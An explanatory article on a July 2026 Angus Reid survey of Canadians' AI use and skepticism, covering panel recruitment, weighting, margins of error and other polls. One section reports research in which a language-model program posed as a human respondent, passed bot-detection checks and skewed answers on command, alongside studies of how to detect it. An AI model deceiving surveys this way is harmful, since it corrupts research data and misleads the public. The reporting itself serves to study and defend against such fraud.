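# The July 2026 Angus Reid survey on Canadians' skepticism about AI

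## What the survey found and who conducted it

In July 2026 the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit Canadian polling organisation, released a survey on how Canadians use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they expect it to affect their society. Most respondents were skeptical about its long-term effects, even though Canadians now use AI more often than in the autumn of 2025 and most respondents said they knew at least something about it.

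Two news outlets reported the figures: VOCM, a radio station in St. John's, Newfoundland, and 华侨网, a Canadian news site. 华侨网 had posted its Chinese-language article, *人工智能使用量持续增长* ("AI use keeps growing", 2026), by 9 July.

| Subject | Reported result, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Deeply skeptical" of AI's long-term impacts | A "majority"; no percentage reported |
| Use AI several times a day | 16%, up from 10% in November 2025 |
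| Say AI is more likely to create inequality in society | 56% |
| Say AI will promote equality | 7% |
| Reject the idea that everyone has the same opportunity to benefit from AI | 68% |
| Worry that relying on AI will affect critical thinking and problem-solving | 41% |
| Say it is getting harder to tell real content from AI-generated content | 36% |

The two accounts agree on all the findings they share, which are daily use, the 56% and the 68%. This is weak confirmation because both accounts probably draw on the same release. Only 华侨网 reports the 7%, and it attached a disclaimer that it had not verified the article's content. The last two rows and the claim about a "deeply skeptical" majority come only from VOCM.

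Respondents who expected AI to create inequality outnumbered those who expected it to promote equality by eight to one. Together, these two groups make up only 63% of the sample, and neither outlet reported how the other 37% answered. They may have expected no difference, expected effects in both directions, or had no opinion. Similarly, the 32% outside the 68% figure could include people who were unsure as well as people who think everyone does have the same opportunity. Only a minority of respondents reported each of the two worries at the bottom of the table, so the survey does not support a headline that "most Canadians" fear for their critical thinking.

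### Active use and passive exposure

Much of the survey depends on what it means to "use" AI. The tools that come to mind first, such as ChatGPT, are generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a typed request, known as a prompt. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (Hahmann and Lovei, 2026) describes generative AI as tools trained on large datasets that people use to create new content and to help with tasks such as answering questions.

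Active use means deliberately asking an AI tool for something, such as asking ChatGPT to plan a week of meals. Passive exposure means encountering AI output without having asked for it, such as an AI-written summary above the search results for a bus timetable. People may not notice when this happens. 华侨网 listed search engines, apps, customer service platforms and the media as places where passive exposure occurs.

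In the July survey, people with higher incomes or a university education were more likely to describe themselves as active users. People with lower incomes and less formal education more often described passive exposure, and some were not sure whether they used AI at all. Surveys probably undercount passive exposure, because people can report it only when they recognise it.

The institute's earlier questionnaire avoided the difficulty by asking only about active use. In October 2025 the Angus Reid Institute (2025) asked how often people had used, over the past three months, an AI platform "where you enter a query or prompt" and get an output, "like ChatGPT". A person who had met AI only in search summaries should have answered "not at all". The institute asked everyone about personal use outside work, and asked people with jobs a separate question about use at work. The highest frequency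 people could choose was "Several times a day".

VOCM used the same phrase for the July figure, which suggests that the institute repeated the question. If it did, active use rose from 10% to 16%. If the July question asked about AI in general, part of the rise could come from people who had started to count the AI built into their phones and search engines.

### The earlier polls

The institute had already polled Canadians on AI twice in the preceding year. It conducted the first poll among 2,028 adults from 24 to 29 October 2025 and published the results on 20 November as *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* (2025). The release covered familiarity with AI, personal and workplace use, trust in the information AI gives, and hopes and fears about AI. About two-thirds of respondents had used an AI platform for personal purposes in the previous three months. Only 31% agreed that AI would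 make life easier for everyone.

The phrase "since November" in the July reports almost certainly refers to this poll, which was published in November but conducted in late October. The share of Canadians using AI several times a day therefore rose by six percentage points in roughly eight months, from one in ten to about one in six.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the six-point change. The institute draws its respondents from the Angus Reid Forum, an online panel of volunteers, and most surveys on the panel have 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, according to the Forum's *Methodology*. Even if the July survey had only 1,000, the standard formula for random samples would put the margin of error on the change at a little under three points. That formula is only a rough guide for a volunteer panel, but the change is more than twice that margin.

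The Angus Reid Institute ran the second poll from 7 to 11 May 2026 and published it on 2 June, the week the federal government was due to present its national AI strategy. *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) therefore dealt mainly with regulation, jobs and the data centres that AI runs on. The institute reported a sample of 1,803 adults in its methods note but based its charts on 1,680, and it did not explain the difference. The release has no figures on how often people use AI, so October is the only baseline for July.

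In October, 78% of respondents said AI would create a prosperity gap between people who are comfortable with the technology and people who are not. In July, 56% said AI was more likely to create inequality in society. The questions differed, so these figures do not show a 22-point fall. A respondent could easily accept the October statement while doubting that society as a whole would become more unequal, and the July question also seems to have let people choose equality or neither. The two news accounts give an earlier value for only one July result, the figure for frequent use.

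### Details missing from the news accounts

Neither VOCM nor 华侨网 reported when in the summer of 2026 the institute conducted the survey, how many people answered, or how it worded the questions. They also gave no breakdown by age, region or sex, and no percentages for the differences by income and education, so their reports don't show how much more likely some groups were to be active users.

The omission matters most for the best-known finding. VOCM wrote that a majority was "deeply skeptical" but gave no percentage, so the share could be 51% or 90%. The station also did not report the survey question. Respondents may have chosen those words from a list of answers, or the institute may have used them to summarize replies to several questions. 华侨网 wrote more mildly that Canadians are more skeptical than enthusiastic about AI, which could describe people who are only slightly skeptical.

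The figures of 41% and 36% are also hard to interpret without the questionnaire. In October, 95% of respondents agreed that AI-related misinformation would become a major challenge for society. By comparison, 36% seems low for the closely related concern that real and AI-generated content are getting harder to tell apart. The question format may explain the difference. Most people agree when a pollster reads out a worrying statement, but when they are asked to pick their main concerns from a list, each concern gets a much smaller share. If the July question used a list, 41% is the share who ranked weaker thinking among their chief worries, and many of the other 59% may worry about it too. If people answered yes or no to each statement, most Canadians do not share the worry at all. The news accounts do not specify which format the survey used.

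The institute usually supplies such details. Its October release came with the field dates, the sample size, the questionnaire and tables of results by age, sex, region and education. The Angus Reid Institute's *About the Institute* sets out a code of ethics that commits it to describing its methods in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results. The details are therefore more likely missing because the news reports were brief than because the institute withheld them.

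### The institute and the company of the same name

Angus Reid, a Canadian pollster and sociologist, founded the institute in October 2014. It is a registered charity that studies public opinion on social, economic and political questions and publishes the results for free. An endowment from the Reid family pays for part of the work, and other non-profit organisations and selected partners fund the rest project by project.

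In *Quality & comprehensive polling, no fees*, Reid (2023) wrote that the Angus Reid Institute takes no paying clients. Its partners are non-profit, academic and "quasi-governmental" bodies, which must agree to full transparency. The institute covers half the cost of each joint project. Reid added that organisations that want to ask leading questions or choose which results are released should go elsewhere.

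These are the founder's own assurances, but the institute did commission and pay for its October and May AI surveys itself, which supports them in one respect. It may well have paid for the July survey too, but the funder isn't named in either news account.

The Angus Reid Group is a different organisation, a market research company that works for businesses and other clients. Reid started a firm of that name in 1979, sold it to the French company Ipsos in 2000 and launched the present one in 2019. The Angus Reid Institute's *Privacy Policy* (2025) calls the company "a separate commercial entity", which is accurate but understates how closely the two work together, since the institute conducts all its polling on the company's Angus Reid Forum.

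The company also publishes its own survey series on the same subject, which is easily confused with the July survey. For the second wave, reported in Angus Reid's *Canadians & AI* (2026), the company surveyed 2,020 people from 11 to 18 February 2026. It found that 70% had used AI in the past three months and concluded that skepticism about AI's long-term impact remained. In *AI Is Everywhere in Daily Life*, Eliopoulos, a company executive, wrote of "broad, deeply held skepticism" in those results. The July reports are very similar in theme and wording, and VOCM referred only to "a new Angus Reid survey", which could mean either organisation. 华侨网 resolved the ambiguity by naming the non-profit institute.

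The two series very likely began with the same round of interviews. The company's first wave and the institute's October poll have the same dates (24–29 October 2025) and sample size (2,028), and several of their results match, including the 31% who thought AI would make life easier.

The Angus Reid Group reported that 14% of Canadians used AI several times a day in October 2025, but the July reports put the earlier figure at 10%. The figures probably differ because the company counted both work and personal use, while the Angus Reid Institute counted only personal use. That would fit VOCM's description of the increase as one in "personal use", and the company's October figure for any use (68%) being slightly higher than the institute's figure for personal use (65%).

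Because of this difference, joining the two series into one trend could mislead. The company's figure for use several times a day rose to 18% in February 2026, and the institute's figure for July was 16%. The lower July figure more likely reflects a narrower measure than a decline, and use was probably still spreading.

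## How an online panel comes to stand for Canadians

Everyone who answered the Angus Reid Institute's October 2025 poll had already joined the Angus Reid Forum, and the July respondents presumably had too. How well their answers represent other Canadians depends on who joins, whom the institute invites and how it then adjusts for imbalances in the sample.

### Joining the panel and getting an invitation

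Most members of the Angus Reid Forum first come across it online. The Angus Reid Institute's *How we poll* describes banner advertisements on many websites and partnerships with charities and other NGOs. The Forum also recruits through "quick polls", one-click questions on web pages, but never publishes their results. People who respond must confirm that they want to join (double opt-in), then fill in a profile with their age, gender, place of residence and other details. The Forum verifies their email and internet addresses. Members earn points for each survey and can exchange 2,500 of them for a $25 gift card. The Angus Reid Group reports more than 250,000 active members in Canada and the United States combined.

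For each survey, the institute draws up a matrix of how many people it wants from each part of the population. It picks members at random to fill the matrix and emails them a link, which they open with a username and password. If more members qualify than the survey needs, the Forum also considers how recently they took part, what they have answered on the topic before and how good their past answers were. Surveys usually stay open for one to five days.

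Critics object that people choose to join online panels. The institute replies that members cannot choose their surveys, because it invites a random portion of the panel to each one. That is true, but it doesn't address how people join. A random draw gives a fair picture of the panel, but Canadians who never joined have no chance of being selected.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standards for the Conduct of Government of Canada Public Opinion Research* (2020) sets the federal rules for online surveys that outside firms conduct for the government. For a probability sample, the pollster must select respondents at random from the whole target population, and everyone in that population must have a known chance, above zero, of being selected. A sample of Forum members meets neither condition for Canadian adults in general. The Forum calls its method "non-probability sampling".

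### Weighting the answers

The people who answer a survey never quite match the makeup of the country. Some groups reply more readily than others, and pollsters often interview extra people in small provinces to be able to report results there. In the charts of its June 2026 release, the Angus Reid Institute listed 119 respondents from Saskatchewan out of 1,680, or 7%, although the province has about 3% of Canada's population. Ontario had 28% of respondents but has nearly 39% of the population. These are evidently the counts before any correction. Without one, Saskatchewan residents would have more than twice the influence on the results that their share of the population justifies.

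Weighting corrects this by counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. Suppose 30% of adults in a country have a university degree. A pollster asks 100 people, half of them graduates, whether they use AI every day.

| | Share of population | Respondents | Weight | Daily users | Daily users after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 30% | 50 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 |
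| No degree | 70% | 50 | 1.4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | | 30 | 26 |

Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so graduates get 30/50, or 0.6. The raw result of 30% was too high because the sample had too many graduates, who use AI more than other people do. Weighting lowers the result to 26%.

The institute used census figures to weight its October and May samples by region, gender, age, household income and education. Weighting by all five traits at once is hard because seven regions, two genders, three age groups, five income bands and three levels of education make 630 combinations, which leaves about three respondents for each in the October sample of 2,028. Pollsters therefore commonly adjust one trait at a time and repeat until all of them match the census, a method known as raking. The institute does not name its method in its releases.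 The Forum lists race and voting behaviour among the traits it weights by, but the method notes for the October and May polls list neither as a weighting trait. The May note mentions ethnic status only as a trait on which the panel as a whole resembles the population.

Income is probably the least reliable of the five. The income groups in the June charts add up to 1,438 people, so about one respondent in seven is missing from them, most likely because they declined to give their income. The institute doesn't explain in the release how it weighted those people.

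Weighting also makes the result somewhat less precise. A respondent with a weight of 1.4 counts as 1.4 people but gave only one person's answer. In the invented poll, the weights add about 16% to the variance, a measure of how much the result would differ from one sample to the next. The 100 interviews therefore give about the same precision as 86 unweighted ones.

### What weighting cannot repair

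The invented poll may also be wrong if panel members differ from other people with the same education. Suppose that people who would never join a panel are half as likely to use AI daily as members with the same education, so that 20% of graduates and 10% of everyone else do. Since most of the population never joins, the true national figure is close to 13%, but the weighted poll still gives 26%. The pollster has the right proportion of graduates but can't correct for the kind of people who click on banner advertisements, because no census counts them. Weighting up the non-graduates also gives more influence to people who are unusual for their group. Interviewing 10,000 members instead of 100 would reduce random variation, but the estimate would stay near 26%.

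This hardly matters on many subjects, but people who join a web panel are probably a good deal more likely than others to have tried ChatGPT. Every member of the Forum has internet access, noticed an invitation, set up an account and is content to answer questions on a screen. The panel therefore probably overstates how much Canadians use AI. The people it is most likely to miss resemble those in the July survey who weren't sure whether they used AI.

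The effect on skepticism is harder to guess. If people at ease with technology worry less about it, the panel understates the country's skepticism. But the Forum also says that many members join to share their views, and such people may hold stronger views than others. Jost (2026) argues that in research on political communication, the way researchers recruit people shapes who responds, and that trust in institutions and judgments of whether news is credible, both closely related to attitudes to AI, may vary with the recruitment method.

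The Angus Reid Group reports on "online Canadian adults", while the institute wrote "Canadian adults" about what were very likely the same October interviews. The Group's phrase is more exact, but the larger uncertainty concerns the millions of people who are online and have never joined a panel. People without internet access make less difference. The Forum estimates that more than 95% of the population is online, so even if nobody offline used AI several times a day, July's 16% would fall only to about 15%.

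Elections offer a rare chance to check the panel's estimates against a known result. Hudson, in *Angus Reid Institute's election projections are a statistical bullseye*, reported that the institute's final projection for the 2025 federal election had the Liberals at 44% and the Conservatives at 40%, against results of 43% and 41%. Hudson is the company's vice-president of marketing, but anyone can check the vote counts. The result is good evidence that the panel can represent voters. It is weaker evidence that the panel can represent Canadians' views on AI, because election projections rely on tools that the AI survey lacks. The Forum projects elections with a statistical model of turnout and vote choice, and it can weight its members by their last vote, which is closely tied to their next one. There is no official count of AI users that could be used for weighting in the same way.

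### The margin of error

For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction takes in the true value 19 times out of 20. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin, and quote one figure for the whole survey.

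The margin of error for the October sample is 1.96 × √(0.25/2,028), or 2.2 percentage points. The Angus Reid Institute reported 1.5, which would require about 4,270 respondents. The Angus Reid Group gives 2.2 for the same sample size and dates, so the institute's figure is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps left over from the method note of a larger survey. None of the October findings depends on this figure.

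The June release has a different discrepancy, with 1,803 respondents in its method note and 1,680 in its charts. The regional counts in the charts add up to 1,680, which rules out a simple misprint. The institute may have removed 123 people in its quality checks after writing the note. The margin of error is 2.3 points for the larger number and 2.4 for the smaller, and both round to the 2 that the institute printed.

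The margin of error is much wider for parts of a sample. For the 119 people surveyed in Saskatchewan, the formula gives plus or minus 9 points, so a difference of a few points between that province and another means little.

Pollsters disagree about whether to print a margin of error for a volunteer panel. The institute introduces its margin with the words "for comparison purposes only" and says it is the margin for a probability sample of the same size. That is accurate, but a hurried reader will still remember "plus or minus 1.5". Public Services and Procurement Canada's federal standards prohibit a firm proposing a non-probability survey from stating a margin of error, suggesting that its sample is as precise as a random one of similar size, or calling the sample representative. The standards apply only to research that the government commissions, so the institute does not break them when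 it uses such language about polls it pays for itself.

In *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025), The Canadian Press told readers that an online survey of 1,518 people by the polling firm Leger "can't be assigned a margin of error". It attributed the rule to the Canadian Research Insights Council, the polling industry's professional body, which says this is because online surveys do not sample the population at random. The council announced national standards in *CRIC Issues New Public Opinion Research Standards* (2019), during that year's election campaign, to help journalists and the public judge published polls.

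Ipsos Reid, the successor to the firm that Angus Reid sold in 2000, once explained more fully that to apply the classical formula to an online panel, a pollster would have to assume that the people who don't respond are missing at random. Ipsos Reid switched to "credibility intervals", which combine the survey data with prior assumptions. The federal standards exclude these intervals too, as alternative measures of precision.

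Hudson concedes that critics are technically correct about panels but argues that no poll today should confidently claim a traditional margin of error, since so few people respond to any of them. This argument has some merit. The institute cites the 6% response rate that the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reported for its telephone polls in 2018. When 94 people in 100 don't take part, the other six have largely selected themselves, even if the pollster dialled at random. But this is a reason to print no margin for either kind of poll, which undermines the comparison the institute invites.

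Hudson prefers to judge pollsters by their results, and says the Angus Reid Institute has missed by an average of under three points per party across dozens of elections. A random sample of 2,000 voters would miss by less than one point on average. The institute's record is therefore consistent with errors well beyond the stated margin of error, which is best read as the survey's minimum uncertainty.

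### Testing the rise from 10% to 16%

The federal standards also rule out inferential statistics, such as significance tests, for panels of this kind. A test can still show how easily chance could have produced the rise in frequent use, but only on the assumption that the Forum behaved like a random sample of Canadians.

Since VOCM and 华侨网 gave no size for the July sample, the calculation assumes 1,500, the middle of the Forum's usual range. The standard error of the difference between the two polls is then

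√(0.10 × 0.90/2,028 + 0.16 × 0.84/1,500) = 0.0116

or about 1.2 percentage points. The rise of six points is about 5 standard errors. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million pairs of polls.

Weighting makes the real standard error larger. If it doubled the variance, the rise would be 3.7 standard errors, which chance would still produce in only about one in 4,000 pairs of polls. Doubling is a cautious assumption, since correcting the regional imbalance in the June poll would by itself add less than a tenth to the variance. Even if the July sample had only 1,000 people, weighting doubled the variance and rounding turned a rise of five points into six, the rise would be 2.7 standard errors, above the conventional threshold of 1.96.

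All of this concerns sampling error, which comes from chance in which people a pollster draws. Statistics Canada's *Analytical Guide* to one of its own surveys separates this from non-sampling errors, which arise in nearly every other part of a survey and affect even a full census. A change in the question's wording or in the panel between October and July would be a non-sampling error, and no sample size would reveal it. Eight months of new advertising may have brought in members who are keener on technology, and people who answered questions about AI in October may have become curious and tried it. The institute limits the latter effect by not inviting the same members repeatedly on one subject.

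A steady bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure. If the panel always contains twice the country's share of frequent users, the true share would have risen from 5% to 8%. That is still growth of more than half, but a rise of three points instead of six. The company's own tracker also recorded a rise over the winter, but its respondents came from the same Forum, so it can't be used to tell whether the country changed as much as the panel did.

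### Careless, fraudulent and AI-generated answers

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that each completed questionnaire comes from a person who read the questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) challenged that assumption. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, used a commercial language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, to build a program that takes surveys by itself. The program took on an invented identity, kept its answers consistent with it and passed nearly all of the standard questions that pollsters use to catch bots and inattentive people. When told to, it also skewed its answers to change a poll's result. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer systems have since far surpassed.

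This showed what such a program can do, but Westwood acknowledged that nobody has precisely measured how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) focus on that gap in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a program that completes a survey from a link it is given, and a program that has an account and a history in a managed panel and goes undetected from one survey to the next. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. They also object that others cannot check the results because Westwood withheld the code. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

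Their distinction matters for the Angus Reid Forum, where a fake respondent would need an account, a plausible profile and a record of acceptable answers. These are real obstacles, but anyone can join, and gift cards give people a reason to cheat.

The best attempt to count AI respondents also involves Prolific. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a preregistered study that looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents recruited from 10 suppliers. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarizes the research with slightly different totals and puts the share of likely AI responses below 1%. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector was tested in a trial and flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans.

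That is a strong result against ordinary chatbots, which completed most of the surveys done by AI in the trial. It is less reassuring about programs designed to escape detection, because this kind of count includes only what the detector can find. Prolific also has a commercial interest in a low number. Still, this is the only one of these studies that looked for AI agents across many suppliers, and it found few.

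Some papers report much higher figures, mostly for people who use AI to help them write. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to some of its researchers' own studies. One participant wrote of not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do". A review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported AI use in text-heavy online tasks at close to a third. People have much less reason to ask AI for help with an opinion poll that consists mainly of ticking boxes.

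Fake answers can do more damage when a result is close. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported Westwood's estimate that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have reversed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The July finding on inequality would be much harder to reverse. In a sample of 1,500, with 56% expecting inequality and 7% equality, it would take about 735 added fake answers predicting equality to bring the two sides level.

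The rise in frequent use is more exposed. About 100 fake respondents who all claimed to use AI several times a day would be enough to lift a true 10% to 16%. At the rate the Prolific researchers found, a sample of 1,500 would contain fewer than 15, which could account for less than one point of the increase. (Anyone who hands a survey to a chatbot is, of course, a user of AI, and might truthfully belong in the category.)

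Careless people may be a bigger problem than bots. The researcher Litman draws this conclusion in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, based on studies conducted between 2018 and 2023. In those studies, most respondents who gave poor-quality answers on Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk were human. The studies predate the most capable AI agents, but people still answer carelessly.

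Random clicking distorts small percentages most. If one in ten respondents had picked at random among three answers to the July question on inequality, they would have supplied about three of the seven percentage points for "equality". The true share of Canadians who see AI as an equalising force could therefore be even smaller than the survey suggests.

The Angus Reid Group screens for all of this with its own software, Survey Sentinel, and checks response times and consistency. It reports removing 4% of answers, compared with an industry average of 22%. The company presents the low figure as a sign of a clean panel. It may well be one, since members have accounts and histories to protect, but a filter that missed most of the bad answers would also produce a low figure.

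## What "deeply skeptical" means and whether other polls agree

VOCM reported that most Canadians are "deeply skeptical" of AI's long-term impacts. People can be skeptical of AI in several ways. Some doubt that it works at all, some use it daily but don't trust its answers, some expect it to harm society, and some want companies to slow down or stop developing it. A person can hold any of these views without the others. For example, an accountant may expect AI to put accountants out of work because it is so good at bookkeeping.

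Polls on AI often seem to conflict when they have measured different things. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, reports that attitudes to AI are multifaceted and that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

### Which kinds of skepticism the institute measures

The Angus Reid Institute did not ask in its October 2025 poll whether AI works. The closest item was the statement that AI will make life easier for everyone, which 69% rejected. Some of them may think AI is useless, but others may think it will help only some people. Another result suggests that few Canadians doubt AI's abilities: 86% agreed that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and people who thought AI couldn't do the work would have little reason to expect that.

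Leger's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 57% of Canadians said in August 2025 that they had used an AI tool, and three-quarters of those users rated the experience as good or excellent. People who had never tried AI may be more doubtful.

Distrust of AI's answers is a separate matter, which the Angus Reid Institute measured by asking people how trustworthy they found the information they got from AI, first in general and then on four subjects. Most trusted AI's information about products and travel, and most distrusted its information about current events and health. The institute reported these as the views of "Canadians", but according to its questionnaire, it asked only people who had used AI for personal purposes in the previous three months. That leaves out 35% of the sample, probably including many of the people who trust AI least.

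Health and wellness advice was the most common personal use of AI in the October poll, even though most users did not trust AI on health. They may check the answers elsewhere, or find a doubtful answer better than none. Narrative Research's *Canadians are widely using AI-based tools and services* (2026) reports limited trust of another kind, "emotional trust", because most Canadians see AI as a functional tool and not as a companion. People can lack emotional trust in a tool without doubting its accuracy.

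The institute's questions deal mainly with harm to society. In October the Angus Reid Institute gave all respondents nine statements and asked how far they agreed with each. Six describe a harm:

- AI will destroy more jobs than it creates.
- It will make people too dependent on technology.
- It poses a serious risk to privacy.
- Advanced AI could act against human values within the respondent's lifetime.
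- Misinformation made with AI will become one of society's biggest challenges.
- AI will open a prosperity gap between people who are comfortable with technology and people who are not.

Two of the other statements are favourable (AI will make life easier for everyone, and AI is a force for good). The last is about respondents' ability to spot AI-generated content. VOCM's phrase about "long-term impacts" belongs with the six harms, so the July finding is most likely about what Canadians expect AI to do to their society, and is weak evidence of whether they find it useful.

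The institute has less evidence on outright opposition to AI. In May 2026, 68% of respondents said they would oppose a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, but people object to many kinds of large buildings near their homes, including ones they want built somewhere. In the same poll, more people thought large data centres were good for Canada's ability to compete in AI and technology (38%) than bad (20%).

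### The AI Perspectives Index

The institute used the October answers to sort respondents into four groups, from most hopeful to most worried, and called the result the AI Perspectives Index.

| Group | Share of respondents | How the institute describes them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Optimists | 11% | See AI as a force for good and trust it far more than others do, but share concerns about misinformation and privacy |
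| Cautious Users | 32% | Have a negative overall score, but see more benefits than the Skeptics, use AI more and are more willing to adopt it at work |
| Pessimistic Skeptics | 34% | Have a negative overall score, see fewer benefits and use AI less |
| Alarmed Critics | 23% | See nearly all risk and no value |

In its release, the institute says only that it built the index from "a group of positive and negative statements", and it describes the scoring in a separate sheet. These probably came from the list of nine statements. If so, the mix affects the scores, because six describe harms and only two describe benefits.

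If the institute added a point for each favourable statement a person agreed with and subtracted one for each harm, someone who agreed with all eight statements, including that AI is a force for good and will make life easier for everyone, would score minus four. The institute may have corrected for this by giving the favourable statements more weight. Even so, every group except the Optimists, or 89% of Canadians, appears to score below zero. Many of them see real benefits in AI, so a score below zero does not mean that someone is against it.

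The group names can also mislead, since the institute chose them, not the respondents. At least a third of AI users were classed as Skeptics or Critics, although the name "Cautious Users" suggests that users are in that group and non-users are in the others. In the survey, 65% of respondents had used AI for personal purposes, but the Optimists and Cautious Users together make up only 43%. Even if everyone in those two groups had used AI, that leaves 22% of respondents who had used it and were classed as Skeptics or Critics.

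Optimists were a small minority in every group. They made up 15% of the highest income bracket and 8% of the lowest. Men were more likely than women to be Optimists at every age, especially over 54. Young men were the most likely to use AI, but most of them were Skeptics or Critics.

The Skeptics and Critics add up to 57%, so they could be the "deeply skeptical" majority if the institute repeated the index in July. Neither news account mentions the index, however, and the phrase is probably the institute's own summary of the responses, like one in its May poll release. That release referred to "the deep skepticism most Canadians maintain toward AI" after a question about whether the federal government should invest in AI to streamline its services or be cautious about adopting it. Seventy per cent chose caution, but the question did not mention skepticism.

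By two measures, most Canadians are skeptical of AI, but fewer than a quarter are deeply so. In May the institute again asked whether AI is a force for good in society. A quarter agreed, 52% disagreed and 21% strongly disagreed. (The remaining 2% or so presumably strongly agreed.) So 73% rejected the statement, but only 21% rejected it strongly, which is close to the 23% who were Alarmed Critics in October.

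Respondents could disagree that AI is a force for good without thinking it a force for harm. The survey offered no middle option, so people who thought AI was neutral, or good for medicine but bad for politics, had to agree or disagree. Some of the 52% who merely disagreed probably hold views like these.

The result is also more convincing because the question used a favourable statement, and nearly three-quarters of respondents disagreed with it. People tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, which researchers call acquiescence. This probably inflates the share expressing a gloomy view when the statement is worrying, and reduces it when the statement is favourable.

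People aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to strongly disagree that AI is a force for good. In that group, 28% of men and 27% of women strongly disagreed, compared with 14% of men and 17% of women aged 55 and over. Women aged 55 and over were the most likely to disagree overall, at 78%, though they tended to disagree less strongly.

### Two questions about jobs

The institute has asked about AI and jobs in two ways, with very different results. In October it asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or not, that AI "will cause more job losses than jobs that are created because of it". They had no option to say they were unsure, and 86% agreed while 14% disagreed.

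In May the institute asked how AI would change the Canadian job market over the next 10 years or so, and offered five answers. 45% said AI would significantly reduce the number of jobs, 3% said it would significantly increase the number, and 41% expected some losses and some gains. The other 11% expected little or no impact or were not sure.

A person could have given both answers without changing her mind, so the two results don't show that the share of Canadians worried about jobs almost halved in seven months. Someone who expects AI to eliminate 100,000 Canadian jobs and create 80,000 would have agreed in October that losses will exceed gains. In May she would probably have chosen "mixed impact", since she expects both losses and gains, and a net loss of 20,000 is small in a country with many millions of workers. The May question had no option for a modest net loss, so "mixed impact" was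 the closest choice for moderate pessimists.

The May results therefore don't show how many people expected a net loss. The share could be as low as 45%, if everyone who chose "mixed" thought gains would match or exceed losses, or as high as 86%, if they all expected more losses than gains. The true share is very likely somewhere in between. The 86% matches the October figure only by coincidence.

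Besides the answer options, several other things changed between the polls:

- The October statement set no time limit and did not mention Canada, while the May question covered the Canadian job market over about a decade.
- Acquiescence could have raised the October figure but not the May one, because in May there was no statement to agree with.
- In October respondents saw the statement among several others that described harms, which may have put them in a gloomier frame of mind.
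- The institute interviewed two separate samples, and seven months of news about AI and layoffs came in between.

To measure how much the format mattered, the institute would have to randomly assign respondents in a single survey to one version of the question or the other. Any sizeable difference between the two groups would then come from the questions, because the date and sample would be the same.

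The two polls agree on the direction. In October, people who expected a net loss outnumbered the others by six to one. In May, those who expected significantly fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected significantly more by 15 to one. Hardly any Canadians think AI will be good for employment. The October figure is the better measure of how many Canadians think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, although it is probably somewhat too high. The May figure is better for estimating how many expect severe losses.

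### Other Canadian polls

Research Co., a Vancouver polling firm, asked 1,001 Canadian adults to judge AI as a whole in an online survey from 30 June to 2 July 2025. Half called AI a threat to humanity, 37% called it an opportunity, and 13% were not sure (*Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat*, 2025).

That is far from the 86% who told the Angus Reid Group in February 2026 that they worried advanced AI could act against human values in their lifetime. The statement about human values is weaker, since AI could sometimes act against human values without threatening humanity. Research Co. also let people choose a hopeful answer or say they were unsure, whereas the Angus Reid Group asked only for agreement or disagreement. Research Co. got higher numbers in the same survey when it asked about particular worries, with 79% concerned about AI taking over jobs and 71% about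 it causing an event that leads to loss of life. At least 21% of respondents must therefore have worried about a deadly event without calling AI a threat to humanity.

Research Co. also asked what should happen to AI. Forty-nine per cent wanted to slow its development, and 24% wanted it to continue as quickly as possible. Only 13% wanted to abandon AI altogether, the clearest form of opposition in any of these polls.

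The firm announced that Canadians' perceptions of AI had become more negative since its 2023 poll, citing a four-point rise in the share who saw a threat. Chance alone could explain that rise if the earlier sample was about the same size. Support for slowing AI down fell by six points and support for full speed rose by four, a larger shift in the other direction. Both of these changes are slightly more than chance would usually produce. Expecting harm from AI is evidently different from wanting to hold it back, since the number of people who want to slow it can fall while the number who fear it does not.

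The table lists the general questions in order of fieldwork.

| Pollster and fieldwork | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research Co., June–July 2025 | Is AI a threat to humanity or an opportunity? | 50% threat, 37% opportunity, 13% not sure |
| Research Co., June–July 2025 | What should happen to AI development? | 49% slow it down, 24% continue as quickly as possible, 13% abandon it, 14% not sure |
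| Leger, August 2025 | How was your experience with AI tools? (users only) | 75% good or excellent |
| Angus Reid Institute, October 2025 | Will AI make life easier for everyone? | 31% agree, 69% disagree |
| Angus Reid Group, February 2026 | Will AI make life easier for everyone? | 35% agree |
| Angus Reid Institute, May 2026 | Is AI a force for good in society? | 25% agree, 52% disagree, 21% strongly disagree |

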